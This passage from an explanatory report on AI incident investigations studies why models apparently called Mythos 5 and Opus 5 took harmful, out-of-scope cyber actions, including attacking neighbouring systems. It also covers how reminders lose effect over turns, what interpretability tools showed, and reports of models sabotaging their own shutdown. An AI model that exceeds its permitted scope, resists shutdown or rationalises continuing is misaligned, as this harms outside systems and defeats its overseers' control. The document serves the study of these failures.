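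The researchers also edited this model's conclusion directly, which AISI's added statements did not do. The model stopped every time they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and never stopped when the sentence said that it was simulated. So, at least for this model, the written conclusion strongly affected what it did, but the model often failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence.

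Mythos 5 had a similar problem with evidence. The researchers showed each response it had received during the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the responses probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. The model and the evidence were the same, so the difference came from the context, which included everything the model had already done and decided.

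### Why a warning wears off

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 kept going partly because it was already under way. At points just before harmful actions, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the action:

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
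| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A reminder lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own activity. This may help explain why the two inquiries seem to conflict. In Anthropic's experiment, one line saying that a system was real stopped Mythos 5, but in AISI's, sixteen statements did not. Anthropic's line was in the latest response the model had received, and the researchers watched only the next five turns. AISI's statements were in a summary, and the model then had up to 50 turns. But the two incidents also involved different tasks and plans, so the position of the statements is only one possible reason.

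The reminder experiment also shows how narrowly a correct contrastive explanation can apply. The explanation "It would have stopped if somebody had reminded it of the rules" is true if the reminder comes on the last turn, but usually false if it comes two turns earlier. A developer who knew only the first result might put the rules at the start of a long task and expect the agent to follow them throughout.

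### What the internals added

Anthropic also looked at the models' activations, mainly with natural-language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In this method, one language model learns to describe activations in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it does not directly ensure that the description is true.

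Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated during 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, or 19 per cent, the autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The researchers also checked how closely the activations resembled those that usually come before words such as "probably" and "perhaps". They found this resemblance at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in similar control sentences.

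These findings fit the idea that the model had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. The autoencoders can produce false descriptions. They also described 4 per cent of the model's reassuring answers as rationalisations, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that such phrases may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

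These tools, like those that Karvonen and colleagues tested, gave readings of the network's state but no mechanistic explanation of how it turned evidence that the internet was real into a decision to carry on. The incident inquiries relied mostly on the edits.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus over the past year from fully understanding networks' mechanisms towards research that can help with safety sooner. He says incident investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which features of its context drove its decisions. Asking which features drove a decision is a contrastive question.

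Anthropic also asked how the models had come to reason this way, much as one might ask how a glass became fragile. It found no single root cause. Examples of biased reasoning appeared in the training records, but they did not become more common as training went on. More training designed to improve the models' conduct reduced such reasoning on a separate test, which may explain some of the improvement in newer models.

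### When clearer instructions were enough

In an older case, an inquiry made a model's behaviour look less sinister. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. It had given them a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some people took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

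In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the sabotage with Gemini 2.5 Pro and noticed that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When they stated that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the sabotage disappeared in Gemini and in two OpenAI models.

The unclear priority therefore made a difference in that set-up. The result rules out a survival drive strong enough to override a clear instruction there, but not a weaker one. Mythos 5 also usually but not always obeyed an explicit prohibition, so confusion about the rules explains its behaviour less completely.

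Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation did not carry over to every model, though it could still be right about the ones they studied. Palisade later tested thirteen models and found that some interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time, even when explicitly told not to.

### What the inquiries did and did not predict

Case reports are a good way to find failures that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, but its pre-release checks had not indicated anything this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it now includes such exercises in its pre-release tests. Doctors similarly learned of benoxaprofen's danger to elderly patients from case reports.

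A case report also suggests causes to test. The idea that Mythos 5 acted out of ignorance led to the prediction that knowing the truth would stop it, but this prediction failed. Anthropic's prediction about Opus 4.7 succeeded. Each prediction was about a small change to a recorded event.

Case reports are much worse at showing how often something happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs. Few of those transcripts can have recorded a cybersecurity test with accidental internet access, so dividing seven by 481 million would give a misleadingly low estimate of how likely a model is to cause harm in that situation. For a better estimate, we would need to know how many transcripts recorded such a test.

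Simulations can provide a rate of harmful actions, but the rate depends heavily on the scenarios. In Anthropic's replication of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the rates were 60 per cent for Mythos 5, 1 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two sets of tests used different scenarios and counted different actions. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both, but a forecast of the newer models' rates in one set based on the other would have been wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

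The same model also behaved differently across incidents. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time Anthropic placed it at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always proceeded when placed at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours. An explanation of why Opus 5 behaves well in the first case would be a poor basis for trusting it in the second.

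Investigators have so far relied on testing new models to learn how they behave. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This was a useful warning, and the July incident had shown AISI what to look for. But AISI got the result by running the new model, not from an explanation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.
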